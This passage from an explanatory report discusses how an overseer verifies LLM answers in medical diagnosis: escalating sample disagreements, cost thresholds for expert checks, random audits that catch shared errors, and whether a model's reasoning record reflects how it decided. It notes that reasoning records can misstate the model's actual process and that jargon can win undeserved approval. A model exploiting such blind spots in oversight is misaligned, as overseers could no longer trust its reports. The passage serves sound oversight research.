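| Escalate disagreements | 740 | 20 | 260 | 3,300 | 6,900 |
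| Check everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If errors are independent, escalating only the disagreements leads to a smaller loss than checking everything. Giving no answer in those cases is better still if the loss from an unanswered question is below 5, but leaving a patient undiagnosed usually does much more harm. When more errors are shared, 7.3% of the agreed answers are wrong, above the 5% limit, so the overseer should check them too.

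Shared errors make the system look more reliable because they produce fewer disagreements. An overseer who checks only disagreements would never discover the problem. Kiyani and colleagues' method therefore also sends a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers for a full check. In the example, an audit of 400 agreed answers would find about 11 mistakes if the errors were independent and about 29 if more of them were shared.

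*Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly evaluates a verifier by whether the answers it accepts are reliable and numerous enough to justify using it. To certify reasoning, the overseer needs more than agreement among the samples and a grader that prefers the same answer, because the grader must also approve a particular chain of reasoning behind that answer. In training, withholding a reward on a disputed question does little harm, but the model may then learn mostly from questions it already finds easy.

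### Can people settle the disagreement?

The cost rule assumed a perfect check. If a specialist is wrong on a share e of the cases the overseer sends, and the overseer adopts the specialist's answer, the check is worth buying only when

(1 − p − e)L > c

Suppose an answer is 86% likely to be right and the costs are the same as before. If a specialist has a 2% error rate, the left side is 12, so the overseer should consult them. With a 10% error rate it falls to 4, and the overseer should keep the answer. This calculation should use the specialist's error rate on disputed cases, which are probably harder than average.

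Experts disagree on such cases. Davoudi, Romkes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy*, had GPT-5.5 assess the need for 12 kinds of surgery in eight children, using measurements of how they walked. Two surgeons rated its decisions and gave the same rating 79.2% of the time. The model's repeated runs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but on one tendon procedure its decisions earned only 31% of the maximum score from one surgeon and 25% from the other.

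The surgeons' ratings don't show why a given decision scored low. A decision received 2 points if it was right and had valid reasoning, and 1 point if it was only partly appropriate, which included decisions that went in the right direction but had flawed reasoning. Separate ratings would have shown whether the surgeons objected to the model's decision or to its argument. Both surgeons also said they needed information that the measurements left out, such as a physical examination. When such information is missing, collecting it is more useful than getting another opinion based on the same data.

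Bassett and colleagues had a second panel of specialists re-score 30 model outputs. Its diagnosis scores correlated with the first panel's at only 0.40, and its reasoning scores at 0.31. But the second panel didn't see the patients' records, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Their most senior specialists also reviewed 20 cases in which most models disagreed with the original panel. Judged against the senior diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels. This suggests that the first human verdict shouldn't automatically settle a dispute. But the seniors saw both sides' diagnoses before deciding. The team also chose these cases because the disagreement was so large, so the original panels' mistakes were probably overrepresented.

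A review by two specialists cost an estimated $2 to $40 per case, depending on local salaries. If a wrong diagnosis does $10,000 of harm, a $40 review that catches every error is worth buying whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.4%. Nearly every case is then worth reviewing, and the limit is the number of available specialists.

Human reviewers are most useful when they form their own view first. In the hospital-agent study, doctors wrote their own diagnosis before they saw the agent's or the one on record. An overseer could likewise have the reviewer write their own answer before seeing A and B, then show them the grader's objections to specific steps. None of these medical studies tested whether people correctly judge a conflict between a vote and a process grader.

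### What a record of the reasoning is worth

A doctor may have to explain a diagnosis to a patient, and a bank may have to explain why it refused a loan. Being told that six of eight samples agreed gives the person affected nothing to dispute, whereas a written argument lets them point out that a test result is wrong or that nobody considered another explanation.

The record is valuable only if someone can check it against sources outside the model. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) argues that a laboratory measurement is a better reference than another language model's answer, because the second model may share the first one's errors. It adds that in open-ended fields such as diagnosis and legal analysis, a check can confirm what an argument includes but can't prove that the argument left nothing out. A list of obligations like the one in VeriDx reduces this problem, but only for omissions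 that its writers anticipated.

In the hospital-agent study, reasoning with more clinical terms was no more likely to accompany a correct diagnosis, and if anything slightly less likely. A reviewer who takes technical language as a sign of quality could therefore approve a worse answer.

A record of reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision can still justify that decision if the evidence it cites is real and supports the conclusion. An overseer should present it as an argument for the decision, not as an account of how the model made it. If A is probably right but all six of its chains are flawed, someone has to write a sound argument before the overseer can defend the decision, even if the answer stays the same.
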